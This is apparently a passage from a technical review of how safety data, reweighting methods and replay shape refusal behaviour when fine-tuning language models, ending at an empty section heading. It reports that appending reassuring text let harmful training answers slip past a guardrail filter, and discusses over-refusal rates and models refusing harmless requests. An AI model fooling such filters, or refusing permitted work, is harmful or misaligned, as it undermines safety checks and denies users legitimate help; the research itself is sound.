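*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a stricter test of a detector of harmful prompts. Because the detector's training data, WildGuardMix, and the WildJailbreak test both draw on WildChat, the researchers selected 412 test prompts that share little wording with the training data and use types of attack missing from it. Performance fell only modestly. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to chat models, which have to respond safely to a prompt rather than just label it.

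### The quality and variety of the safety data

Even with safety data held at 15% of the mixture, Aakanksha and colleagues got very different results depending on which answers they trained on. They had two answers to each prompt and used GPT-4 to choose the better one. Models trained on the chosen answers gave harmful responses 13.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for models trained on randomly picked answers. The Llama 3 researchers also concluded that quality mattered more than quantity, after finding errors and inconsistencies in the examples they had bought from vendors.

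The types of harm in the safety data also mattered. Aakanksha and colleagues separated "global" harms, which people recognise everywhere, from "local" ones, which depend on a particular culture. In one comparison using the 15% mixture and DPO after supervised fine-tuning, models trained on both types gave harmful answers to 12.9% of the global test prompts, compared with 8.0% for models trained only on local harms. The researchers could not fully explain this, but it suggests that adding more examples of the harm being tested is not always the best use of the safety share.

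Safety data also has to suit the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from STAR-1, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety score dropped from 90.3 to 54.1. Removing it had the opposite effect on ordinary instruction-following models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97.7 without the reasoning and 91.4 with it. Both comparisons kept the requests and the number of examples the same.

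Careful selection keeps the final dataset small but takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues generated and rated about 41 examples for every one they kept. A developer who can't generate and rate that many examples, or has no reliable way to rate them, may need a larger dataset to reach the same level of safety.

The stated share of safety data can also be wrong if the general data already contains refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) took general examples from Olmo 3's instruction data and removed every reply that opened with a refusal, along with everything derived from WildGuardMix. Without this filtering, a mixture described as 0% safety data may still teach a model to refuse.

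### Borderline examples at the same share

A mixture of 100,000 examples with a 5% safety share could contain 5,000 refusals, or 2,500 refusals and 2,500 helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. The safety share is the same, but only the second mixture trains the model to answer such requests.

Wang and colleagues found that their models over-refused on XSTest. To reduce this, they had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and answers. After filtering, they added the remaining 915 harmless examples to the original 1,000. Both kinds count as safety data, so the safety share was still 100%.

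Averaged over two models, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9%. The share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the average reasoning score rose from 56.3 to 57.2. The harmless examples also nearly doubled the amount of training, so the experiment does not separate the effect of their content from the effect of longer training. Replacing half the harmful requests with harmless ones, keeping the total at 1,000, would better separate these effects.

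Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added benign prompts in jailbreak form. A developer must therefore choose the ratio of harmful to borderline requests separately from the overall safety share. The Llama 3 researchers set this ratio by topic, using a higher proportion of borderline examples in harder risk areas.

Borderline examples need to match the harmful ones in form as well as topic. *How I Aligned Your Model* warns that almost all the short task requests in safety data can end up paired with refusals. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse requests because they are short, even if the data contains plenty of longer harmless requests.

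### Keeping the budget constant

Most of these experiments changed something else along with the safety share.

| Experiment | Share tested | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 0% to 10% safety data | Total grew from 900,000 to 1 million examples |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 0.5% to 9.1% safety data | Total grew from 20,100 to 22,000 examples |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 0%, 15% and 100% safety data | Total fell from 60,000 to 5,457 examples |
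| *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* | 5% to 30% refusals | Amount of training was not fully equal |

The total number of training examples grew by only about a tenth in both the Llama 2 experiment and Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, so extra training probably explains little of the results. But neither experiment can separate the effect of the number of safety examples from that of their share. Changes in total size are a much more serious problem for Aakanksha and colleagues, whose largest mixture had eleven times as many examples as their smallest.

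Suppose a developer has 19,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, so safety data makes up 5% of the mixture. Doubling that share in a run of the same length means replacing 1,000 general examples with safety ones, so a fall in general ability could come from the missing general data. Keeping all the general data instead requires 2,111 safety examples in total and a run about 6% longer, so a gain in safety could come partly from the extra training.

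Comparing runs of equal length can still mislead if researchers test each model only once. With refusals at 30% of the mixture, ALLaM refused 39.9% of benign prompts at step 50 and 19.5% at step 200, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful ones. Cutting the share of refusals to 5% reduced over-refusal by about half as much. Llama was already refusing 35.1% of benign prompts at step 50. A developer comparing shares would need to test each model at several points in training, because the share that looks best early may not be the best at the end.

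## Weighting each training example separately

A global ratio gives every example in a dataset the same weight, but some examples are more useful than others. Wang and colleagues used another model's ratings to select the better safety examples for STAR-1. Most per-example reweighting methods instead estimate how training on each example would change the model's loss on other data, such as a trusted set of safe answers.

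### Using gradients to choose weights

One small step of training on the weighted data changes the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_N g_N),

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and η is the learning rate. Let S be the loss on a separate set of safety data, and g_S its gradient. If the step is small enough to ignore curvature, the new safety loss is

S(θ′) ≈ S(θ) − η(w₁ g₁·g_S + w₂ g₂·g_S + … + w_N g_N·g_S).

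The dot product gᵢ·g_S multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. When it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction and raising wᵢ lowers the safety loss. But the weights add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. Shifting weight to an example therefore lowers the safety loss only if its dot product is above the current weighted average.

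Suppose a model has two parameters, the first of which affects only safety and the second only capability. Example A has the gradient (2, 1), so training on it improves both. Example B has the gradient (−1, 2), so training on it improves capability more than training on A does, but makes the model less safe. The table shows the combined gradient for three choices of weights.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Safety component | Capability component |
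|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Keeping only A raises the safety component from 0.5 to 2 and cuts the capability component from 1.5 to 1. A method based on the safety loss alone would keep only A, however much that reduced capability.

Adding capability to the objective does not necessarily produce a compromise. If safety counts for a share a of the objective and capability for the rest, and w is the weight of A, the rate of improvement is

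a(3w − 1) + (1 − a)(2 − w).

This increases with w when a is above 1/4 and decreases when a is below 1/4, so the best choice is to use only A or only B. To get the middle row of the table, a developer would have to set a minimum of 1.25 for the capability component and improve safety as much as that minimum allows.

These calculations predict the effect of a single step. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) gives the corresponding formula for a model trained to convergence on the weighted data. It contains the same dot product, but first multiplies the safety gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how gradients change as the parameters move. The formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of a neural network. The matrix would also have a billion billion entries for a model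 with a billion parameters. Practical methods therefore use approximations. LESS, for example, ranks training examples by how similar their gradients are to those of examples from the target data.

### Importance weights

Weights can also come from how common each kind of example is. Let P_pool(x) be the probability of drawing example x from the training pool, and P_target(x) its probability in the data on which the model should do well. The importance weight of x is the density ratio

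P_target(x) ÷ P_pool(x).

If borderline requests make up 1% of the pool and 5% of the target, each one gets a weight of 5, and every other example gets 95/99, or about 0.96. The weighted average loss on the pool then equals the average loss on the target. Li and colleagues derived the same ratio of target share to pool share for whole datasets, and importance weighting applies it to single examples.

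Ivanova and Ablin prove that these weights are an optimal solution when training and testing use the same loss and the pool contains every kind of example found in the target. The second condition matters for safety because if the pool contains no refusals of requests for malware, for example, no choice of weights can add them.

The two probabilities are also unknown and hard to estimate for long texts. Data Selection via Importance Resampling (DSIR) estimates them by counting single words and short runs of words in the target and the pool, then samples the pool according to the resulting ratios. Counting words takes little compute, but it may not distinguish a warning about mixing cleaning products from instructions for making a poisonous gas, since the two can share many words.

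### SEAL

Bilevel optimisation instead learns the weights by checking their effect on a trained model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, apply it to fine-tuning data that may contain unsafe answers. They start with a model that has already had safety training and give each of the N fine-tuning examples an adjustable score ωᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

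σᵢ = e^(ωᵢ) ÷ (e^(ω₁) + … + e^(ω_N)).

The method has two objectives, one inside the other.

- The lower-level objective is to find the parameters θ* that minimise the weighted loss on the fine-tuning data.
- The upper-level objective is to choose the scores so that θ* has the lowest possible average loss on a separate safe dataset.

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the scores. Shen and colleagues use a penalty method that adjusts the model and the scores together. It minimises

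(1 − γ) × safe loss + γ × (weighted fine-tuning loss − lowest achievable weighted loss).

The part in brackets is zero when the model fits the weighted data as well as it can, so raising γ makes the lower-level objective count for more. γ starts small and increases during training.

In the full version of the method, a second copy of the model learns from the weighted fine-tuning data alone, while the main copy also learns from the safe data. If the main copy has a higher loss on an example than the second copy, learning safe behaviour has probably made that example harder to fit, so its score goes down. If the main copy's loss is lower, the score goes up.

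The experiments mostly use a version that saves memory by omitting the second copy. It assumes that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly, so the lowest achievable loss is about zero. Each example's score then falls in proportion to the main model's loss on it. A difficult but harmless example can also have a high loss, so this version may discard useful data along with unsafe data.

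SEAL then ranks the examples by their learned weights, keeps a fixed percentage from the top, and fine-tunes the original model on those examples, weighting them equally.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 instructions from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The safe dataset was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. They compared SEAL with random selection, DSIR and SafeInstr. SEAL, random selection and DSIR each kept 80% of the data. SafeInstr, Bianchi and colleagues' method, adds a little safety data, which made up 2% to 3% of the fine-tuning set in this test.

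GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mixture, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. HEx-PHI contains harmful instructions, and the SlimOrca test measures performance on the fine-tuning task.

| Method | HEx-PHI, Llama-3-8B | SlimOrca, Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI, Merlinite-7B | SlimOrca, Merlinite-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 56.3% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
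| DSIR | 54.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| SafeInstr | 64.5% | 54.2% | 62.9% | 53.6% |
| SEAL | 69.3% | 53.9% | 61.5% | 55.8% |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 77.3% | 53.9% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

SEAL did better than SafeInstr on harmful instructions with Llama and slightly worse with Merlinite. On a third test, which used conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did better with both models. Combining the two methods gave the best HEx-PHI results, so adding safety data still helped when the task data had been selected. Win rates measure only which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, so a model can win often and still comply with many harmful requests.

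The test also made selection easier than usual. Unsafe examples were 20% of the mixture and SEAL discarded 20%, so a perfect ranking would have removed almost exactly the right number. The unsafe examples also all came from one separate source, so a developer who knew this could have got the same result by giving that source a weight of zero. Per-example weights are more useful when unsafe answers are scattered through a dataset, because changing the ratio between sources can't remove them.

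When the fine-tuning data was already harmless, SEAL had little effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the average win rate to 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random selection. But random selection did slightly better on HEx-PHI.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much computation the method requires. To reduce it, they trained the selector on a smaller model, either Pythia-2.8B or Phi-3-Mini, and then fine-tuned Merlinite-7B on the selected data. The table shows gains in win rate, in percentage points, over fine-tuning on all the data.

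| Data used | Total hours | Gain in safety | Gain on target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 80% | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia selector | 27 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3 selector | 33 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Random 20% | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| SEAL 20%, Pythia selector | 17 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| SEAL 20%, Phi-3 selector | 23 | 14.2 | 3.3 |

Training on a random fifth of the data took three hours and improved safety about as much as most of the SEAL runs, even though about 20% of that sample would still have been unsafe. This is probably because a shorter run changes an already safe model less. When both methods kept 20% of the data, SEAL did better than random selection on the target task. It improved safety more than random selection only when both kept 80%.

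SEAL ranks task data for an aligned model and does not weight a pretraining corpus. Extending it to a full corpus would take about as much work as pretraining, because the method has to process every document at least once to learn its score. A developer who only needs text for light replay could rank a sample instead, because light replay uses little text.

### Why learned weights can collapse

Methods like SEAL limit the compute they need by updating the model and the example weights together, an approach called warm starting. Ivanova and Ablin show that this can leave almost all the weight on a few examples.

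In the two-example case, if the example weights change much faster than the model, the gradients stay close to (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and weight keeps moving from B to A until B has none. If the model instead had time to retrain after each small change in the weights, it would fit A better, A's gradient would shrink, and there would be less reason to give A more weight.

Ivanova and Ablin analyse this mathematically for losses with a single minimum. When the weights change slowly enough, warm starting follows the exact solution. When they change very fast and converge, there are usually no more non-zero weights than the model has parameters. In the special case where every example's loss has the same curvature, all the weight normally goes to one example.

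In one experiment, the researchers fitted a two-parameter linear model to points from two groups, only one of which resembled the test data. The exact method gave nearly equal weights to the points in that group and almost no weight to the others. The warm-started method ended with only a few non-zero weights, so the model learned from too few points and made larger errors. In a similar run, the weights were concentrated on the right group partway through, but the model had not yet adjusted to them. By the time it had, most of the weights had fallen to zero.

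They also took 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave 90% of them wrong labels. With a suitable ratio between the learning rates for the example weights and the model, warm starting identified the correctly labelled images, and the resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained on those images alone. Training took about 1,000 times as long to converge at the low end of the workable range of ratios as at the high end. Above that range, the example weights became extremely sparse and accuracy fell.

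It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The limit on non-zero weights hardly constrains a model with billions of parameters and 100,000 training examples, and the proofs do not cover losses with many minima. SEAL also limits the damage by using the weights only to rank examples, then retraining on the selected ones with equal weight. But if most weights are close to zero, their order may be largely arbitrary, and a method that keeps 80% of the data has to set its cutoff among those examples.

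### Selecting data for a medical model

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this concentration by running SEAL with Llama 3.1 on the SlimOrca and red-teaming mixture. The top 5% of examples received 42% of the total weight. The effective sample size was 21% of the dataset, meaning that the weighted data was about as informative as an equally weighted dataset one-fifth the size.

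Their method, Scalable Bilevel Data Selection (S-BDS), adds a term to the upper-level objective that penalises uneven weights. If qᵢ is example i's share of the total weight, the term is

λ × (q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q_N log q_N),

which is smallest when all the weights are equal. With λ set to 1, the top 5% of examples received 13% of the weight and the effective sample size rose to 78%. The term requires no extra passes through the model.

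Shi and colleagues used S-BDS to train models that answer patients' questions. Their source was HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the doctors' answers for risk to patients and rated only 28% of them relatively safe. It then rewrote 45,000 answers to make them safer while keeping the useful medical information. The researchers divided the data into three sets with different questions:

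- a safe set of 25,000 rewritten answers that clinicians had reviewed
- a candidate set of 20,000 rewritten answers without clinical review and 5,000 original high-risk answers
- a task set of 50,000 original answers that nobody had screened.

They first compared ways of selecting 80% of the candidate set. The health score measures the quality of medical answers on HealthBench, and the safe rate is the share of answers on PatientSafetyBench that a judge model rated safe. Clinicians agreed with the judge on 88.8% of a sample.

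| Selection method | Health score, Llama 3.1 | Safe rate, Llama 3.1 | Health score, Qwen3 | Safe rate, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole candidate set | 15.1% | 57.3% | 30.8% | 79.8% |
| Random | 14.6% | 62.9% | 31.2% | 81.8% |
| DSIR | 17.0% | 62.7% | 32.4% | 81.3% |
| LESS | 16.5% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 82.0% |
| SEAL | 18.9% | 64.7% | 31.3% | 82.6% |
| S-BDS | 19.0% | 69.3% | 31.8% | 85.6% |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate for both models. DSIR and LESS scored within half a point of random selection on safety, so word counts and gradient similarity barely helped find the safer answers in this test.

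Some of these differences may be due to chance. A random subset should contain the same proportion of high-risk answers as the whole candidate set, yet training Llama on one produced a safe rate 5.6 points higher than training on the whole set. Either the shorter run preserved more of the model's original safety, or results vary this much from one run to another. S-BDS beat SEAL by only 4.6 points, and the researchers used only one random seed. The share of data they discarded also matched the share of high-risk answers they had put in, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

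### Changing the safety weight in the medical model

Shi and colleagues then tested a global ratio, ρ. They combined the safe set with the examples chosen by S-BDS, and drew each training example from this combined set with probability ρ and from the unscreened task set otherwise. Every run had the same number of training steps, which many of the earlier experiments on safety fractions did not ensure.

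| ρ | Health score, Llama 3.1 | Safe rate, Llama 3.1 | Health score, Qwen3 | Safe rate, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 69.7% |
| 0.25 | 20.5% | 42.7% | 33.9% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 21.3% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 20.1% | 64.2% | 33.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 74.7% | 33.0% | 86.3% |

The safe rate rose at every step, while the health score was highest at 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, Llama's safe rate rose by 19.1 points and its health score fell by only 1.5. With safety data alone, its health score was 0.1 points lower than with task data alone.

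The safety data here consisted mostly of full answers to medical questions, rewritten to be safer, so the models also learned the task from it. Refusals of harmful requests contain little medical knowledge, so using more of them would probably lower the health score sooner. Shi and colleagues measured only medical ability, so the results do not show what the models forgot about other subjects.

### Weighting sources at larger scale

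*ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used bilevel optimisation with models of up to 32 billion parameters. It learns a weight for each data source, not each example, so it is a form of per-domain weighting. It learned 18 weights in one experiment and 10 in another, regardless of how many examples the sources contained.

ScaleBiO uses a penalty method like SEAL's to avoid computing second derivatives, and saves memory by updating only a randomly chosen block of the model's parameters at each step. Its memory use grows with model size as it does in ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues ran it on eight H100 processors.

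Small tests with GPT-2 show that ScaleBiO can recover a known answer. In one test, the researchers trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese and used validation data that was 60% Chinese to set each language's share. ScaleBiO learned shares close to 60% for Chinese and 40% for English, as importance weighting would predict. In another test, it gave almost no weight to a source in which the researchers had replaced every answer with a single full stop.

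For mathematics, the researchers used ScaleBiO to set the proportions of 10 sources containing 2.4 million examples, then drew 20,000 training examples in those proportions. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for uniform weighting. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.0%. LESS and another selection method ran out of memory at this model size. On three smaller models, where the other methods did run, ScaleBiO outperformed them all on both benchmarks.

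The best shares differed considerably between model families but less within one. Shares learned on Llama-3-8B also improved Llama-3-70B's score on a conversation benchmark, from 7.85 to 8.05 out of 10. A developer might therefore save computation by learning the shares on a smaller model from the same family.

Pan and colleagues did not test safety or try the method in large-scale pretraining. They warn that optimising the shares for one measure could make a model worse in other respects, including safety.

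Some bilevel methods cannot realistically handle a separate weight for every example. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) treat fine-tuning as a black box and estimate each weight's effect by changing it and observing the resulting model. Updating every weight once requires one more fine-tuned model than there are weights. Their language-model experiment had two weights, one for preferred answers and one for rejected answers, so each round needed three fine-tuned models. Giving each of 100,000 examples its own weight would raise that to 100,001 models per round.

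### Weighting parts of an answer

A single answer can contain both safe and unsafe text, so *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weights short chunks of each answer separately. Its method, STAR-DSS, protects an already safe model when a customer supplies the fine-tuning data. STAR-DSS is unrelated to the STAR-1 dataset.

A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads the request and the answer up to the end of chunk k. Its outputs give a probability Vₖ that the text so far is safe. The loss on each token in that chunk is

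Vₖ × next-token loss + (1 − Vₖ) × λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

When Vₖ is close to 1, the model learns to imitate the text as in ordinary fine-tuning, and when Vₖ is close to 0, it mainly learns to keep its original output probabilities. Goel and colleagues' adaptive penalty has nearly the same form but uses one risk estimate for a whole batch.

Peng and colleagues wrote an example answer to a request for a script to break into a database. The answer opened with a refusal, then made a harmful suggestion, and ended with another refusal. The guardrail's safety score rose during the first refusal, fell sharply at the suggestion and rose again at the end. A filter that judges only the complete answer has to keep or discard all of it.

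Such filters can also be easy to fool. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad, a dataset of only harmful answers, after removing every example that a guardrail flagged. The guardrail missed 3% of the answers, and the fine-tuned model scored 79.2% for safety on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. When they added the same reassuring text to the end of every answer, the guardrail missed 34% and the safety score fell to 14.8%.

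Without the added text, weighting chunks worked better than filtering whole answers. Deep Token, another method in the comparison, applies stronger penalties to the first five tokens of each answer.

| Method | AdvBench safety | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.2% |
| Filtering whole answers | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Deep Token | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| STAR-DSS | 89.4% | 47.3% |

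The gain over filtering may not have come from the finer weights, because STAR-DSS also penalizes moving away from the starting model and filtering does not. Using the same penalty with one score per complete answer would show how much scoring in chunks contributed. The training data was also entirely harmful, so a developer who could identify it would do best not to train on it. The results therefore show how well each method resists bad data, but not how well the model learns a useful task.

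STAR-DSS depends on the guardrail's accuracy. If a guardrail wrongly flags a helpful answer about household chemicals, the model learns less from that answer, which could leave over-refusal uncorrected. Smaller chunks also require more compute. A 300-token answer needs 60 guardrail scores with five-token chunks, or 15 with 20-token chunks, although a developer can compute the scores once and store them.

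### Do finer weights beat a well-tuned ratio?

In principle, per-example weights should do at least as well as a global ratio, because any ratio is one possible setting of those weights. This holds only for the loss used to choose the weights, and only if the method finds the best setting. Warm starting may fail to find it, and a lower loss on sample answers may not mean safer behaviour.

Finer weights can also overfit. In the medical study, S-BDS learned 25,000 weights using 25,000 safe examples. A global ratio is a single number, so a developer can try five values and choose the best on held-out data with little risk of overfitting.

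A fair experiment would tune the mixing ratio as carefully as the example weights, give both approaches the same amount of compute, and test abilities outside the target task. None of the four main studies did all three.

| Method | Ratio used for comparison | Computation | Capability outside the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Safety data fixed at 2% to 3% | Selector added 14 to 20 hours to the cost tests | Not measured |
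| S-BDS | Five values of ρ, all with the same selected data | Equal steps in the ratio test; selector training extra | Not measured |
| ScaleBiO | Uniform weighting of sources | Equal training samples; learning the shares extra | Not measured alongside the mathematics tests |
| STAR-DSS | None | Guardrail scoring extra | MMLU |

Shen and colleagues' closest comparison to a ratio baseline was SafeInstr. They used the share of safety data that Bianchi and colleagues recommended, without tuning it for their own mixture. SEAL beat SafeInstr by 4.8 points on HEx-PHI with Llama, but a larger share of safety data might have removed that lead.

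The medical study gives the best indication of how much the selection method and the ratio ρ each matter. For Llama, replacing random selection with S-BDS raised the safe rate by 6.4 points, while raising ρ from 0 to 1 raised it by 36.7. For Qwen, the gains were 3.9 and 16.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data, but a developer with a poorly chosen ratio would probably gain more from changing it than from learning a weight for each example. Repeating the ratio test with randomly selected candidates would show whether S-BDS still helps at the best ratio.

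Finding a good ratio can take more computation than training a selector, because it requires several runs. In Shen and colleagues' setup, five full fine-tuning runs would take 80 hours, compared with 27 to 33 hours for training a selector and fine-tuning on 80% of the data. In 27 to 33 hours, a developer could try only one or two ratios at full length. Shorter trials would take less computation, but the best ratio can change with the length of the run.

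None of these studies mixed pretraining text with safety data, so they do not test per-example weights for teaching refusal and limiting forgetting together. Such a test would require a base model, a stored sample of its pretraining text and a safety set with borderline examples. One group of runs would tune the replay and safety fractions, and another would learn a weight for each example using a validation loss covering both general text and safe behaviour. Both groups would need the same total computation, including the search for ratios or weights, and the same tests of ASR, over-refusal and general ability. The weights would have to be learned using examples that are not in those tests, or the more flexible method would have an unfair advantage.

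## Keeping safe behaviour through later fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its general ability. A model that already refuses reliably may instead forget how to refuse when it is trained on task data, such as mathematics problems or medical questions, so safety data is worth replaying during this training. SEAL and similar methods remove unsafe examples from the task data, but a model can become less safe even when every task example is harmless.

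### Why harmless task data can weaken refusals

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 7,168 school math problems from GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the prompts in the WildJailbreak test. By the end, the rate was 22.9%, although the math problems had nothing to do with harmful requests.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The first is ordinary forgetting, because task data gives the model no practice in putting safety before helpfulness. The second draws on a finding from about the same time by He and colleagues that some harmless examples make a model more likely to agree to any request, including a harmful one.

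The learning rate also affects how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. For *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate reduced safety more in all three models on most tasks, but it also usually gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for the task has a reason to choose the less safe setting. Mistral-7B, the least safe of the three to begin with, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate.

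### Mixing 2,483 safety examples into mathematics training

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on six passes over GSM8K together with one pass over 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so safety data made up about 5% of the training examples, counting repeats.

The tests used two kinds of harmful request. DirectHarm4 has 400 short, direct requests, much like the safety examples. GSM-Danger has 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party and then wants to write a post urging his friends to hold a drunk-driving competition. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

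The researchers also varied the prompt template, the fixed text a developer wraps around every user's request. The plain template only marks where the request begins and ends, and the Alpaca template adds that dataset's standard wording. A third opens with Meta's safety prompt, which instructs the model to be helpful, honest and safe. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Template in training, then in use | DirectHarm4: original model | Task data only | With safety data | GSM-Danger: original model | Task data only | With safety data |
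|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Alpaca, Alpaca | 4.75 | 46.42 | 1.25 | 4 | 41 | 13 |
| Safety prompt, safety prompt | 0.75 | 15.75 | 2.50 | 0 | 38 | 12 |
| Plain, safety prompt | 0.75 | 1.83 | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Alpaca, safety prompt | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the template stayed the same, the safety examples removed nearly all the damage on requests that resembled them. The safety examples helped much less on GSM-Danger, where ASR remained 9 to 12 percentage points above the original model's. GSM-Danger prompts look like the mathematics problems the model had just learned to answer every time, and none of the safety examples had that form.

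Changing the template worked better on GSM-Danger than adding safety data. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it when people use the model. Including the prompt during fine-tuning as well was much worse, perhaps because the model learned to answer everything that followed it. Lyu and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

In the runs without safety data, changing the template lowered mathematics accuracy slightly, from 33.5% with the safety prompt throughout to 30.0% with the plain template in training and the safety prompt in use. The GSM-Danger results cover only a narrow case, since all 100 prompts are variations on one harmful request. The researchers also trained each model with safety data only once.

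### Generating a substitute for missing safety data

Like pretraining text, a model's safety data is rarely public, so Fang and colleagues get the model to write a substitute, in six steps.

1. **Generate requests.** They tell the model that it refused a request on some topic, such as theft, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply, so that the model carries on by composing one. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
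2. **Generate answers.** They give the model each request afresh and record what it says.
3. **Filter the requests.** They discard near-duplicates, requests that stray from the topic, and the 5% at each extreme of perplexity, which tend to be trivial or garbled.
4. **Rewrite unsafe answers.** A classifier called WildGuard checks every answer. If it flags one as unsafe, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and keep the refusal instead.
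5. **Balance hard and easy cases.** A hard case is a request that the model first answered unsafely. Hard cases are usually less than 10% of the generated set, so the researchers draw equal numbers of hard and easy cases as long as there are enough.
6. **Mix.** The generated examples replace 10% of the task examples. In the GSM8K run, that means about 717 generated examples and 6,451 mathematics problems.

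Generating and cleaning the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor, and a developer can reuse it for other tasks.

The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: two mathematics datasets and one dataset each for sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They compared GR-SAP with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, from which they had removed the answers labelled unsafe. For OLMo 2, whose training data is public, they could also replay the original safety data. The table shows the percentage of answers that WildGuard classified as harmful, averaged over four safety tests. The percentages after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

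| Safety data mixed in at 10% | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Original safety data | 0.60 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

With GR-SAP, every model was at least as safe after fine-tuning as before, and Llama 3 and Mistral became much safer. Replaying a model's own behaviour should not make it safer than it was. The improvement came mainly from rewriting the unsafe answers. Llama 3's harmful rate was 6.28% with no safety data, 4.99% when its unsafe answers were discarded, and 0.58% when they were rewritten. For Llama 3 at least, GR-SAP works largely as new safety training aimed at the model's weak points.

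Only the OLMo 2 experiment compares the substitute directly with real safety data, and the substitute worked as well. But OLMo 2 lost little safety during fine-tuning, so this was an easy test. The generated text also only partly resembled the original data. On MAUVE, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.46 and the answers 0.65, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.24 for three public safety datasets.

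Task accuracy was mostly within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy on pronoun resolution fell from 82.4% to 73.1% and varied widely between runs.

The experiment probably makes GR-SAP look more effective than it is, because WildGuard both selected which answers to rewrite and graded the final models. Any kind of harm that WildGuard misses would go uncorrected and uncounted. Graders can differ a lot. On one test, WildGuard classified 31.4% of the original Mistral model's answers as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 classified only 8.9% that way.

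Fang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. One generated request was for a vivid murder scene in a crime novel, and they describe Llama 3's compliance as a safety failure. A model that learns to refuse such requests will score better on their tests but be less useful to novelists.

### Choosing examples from a public safety dataset

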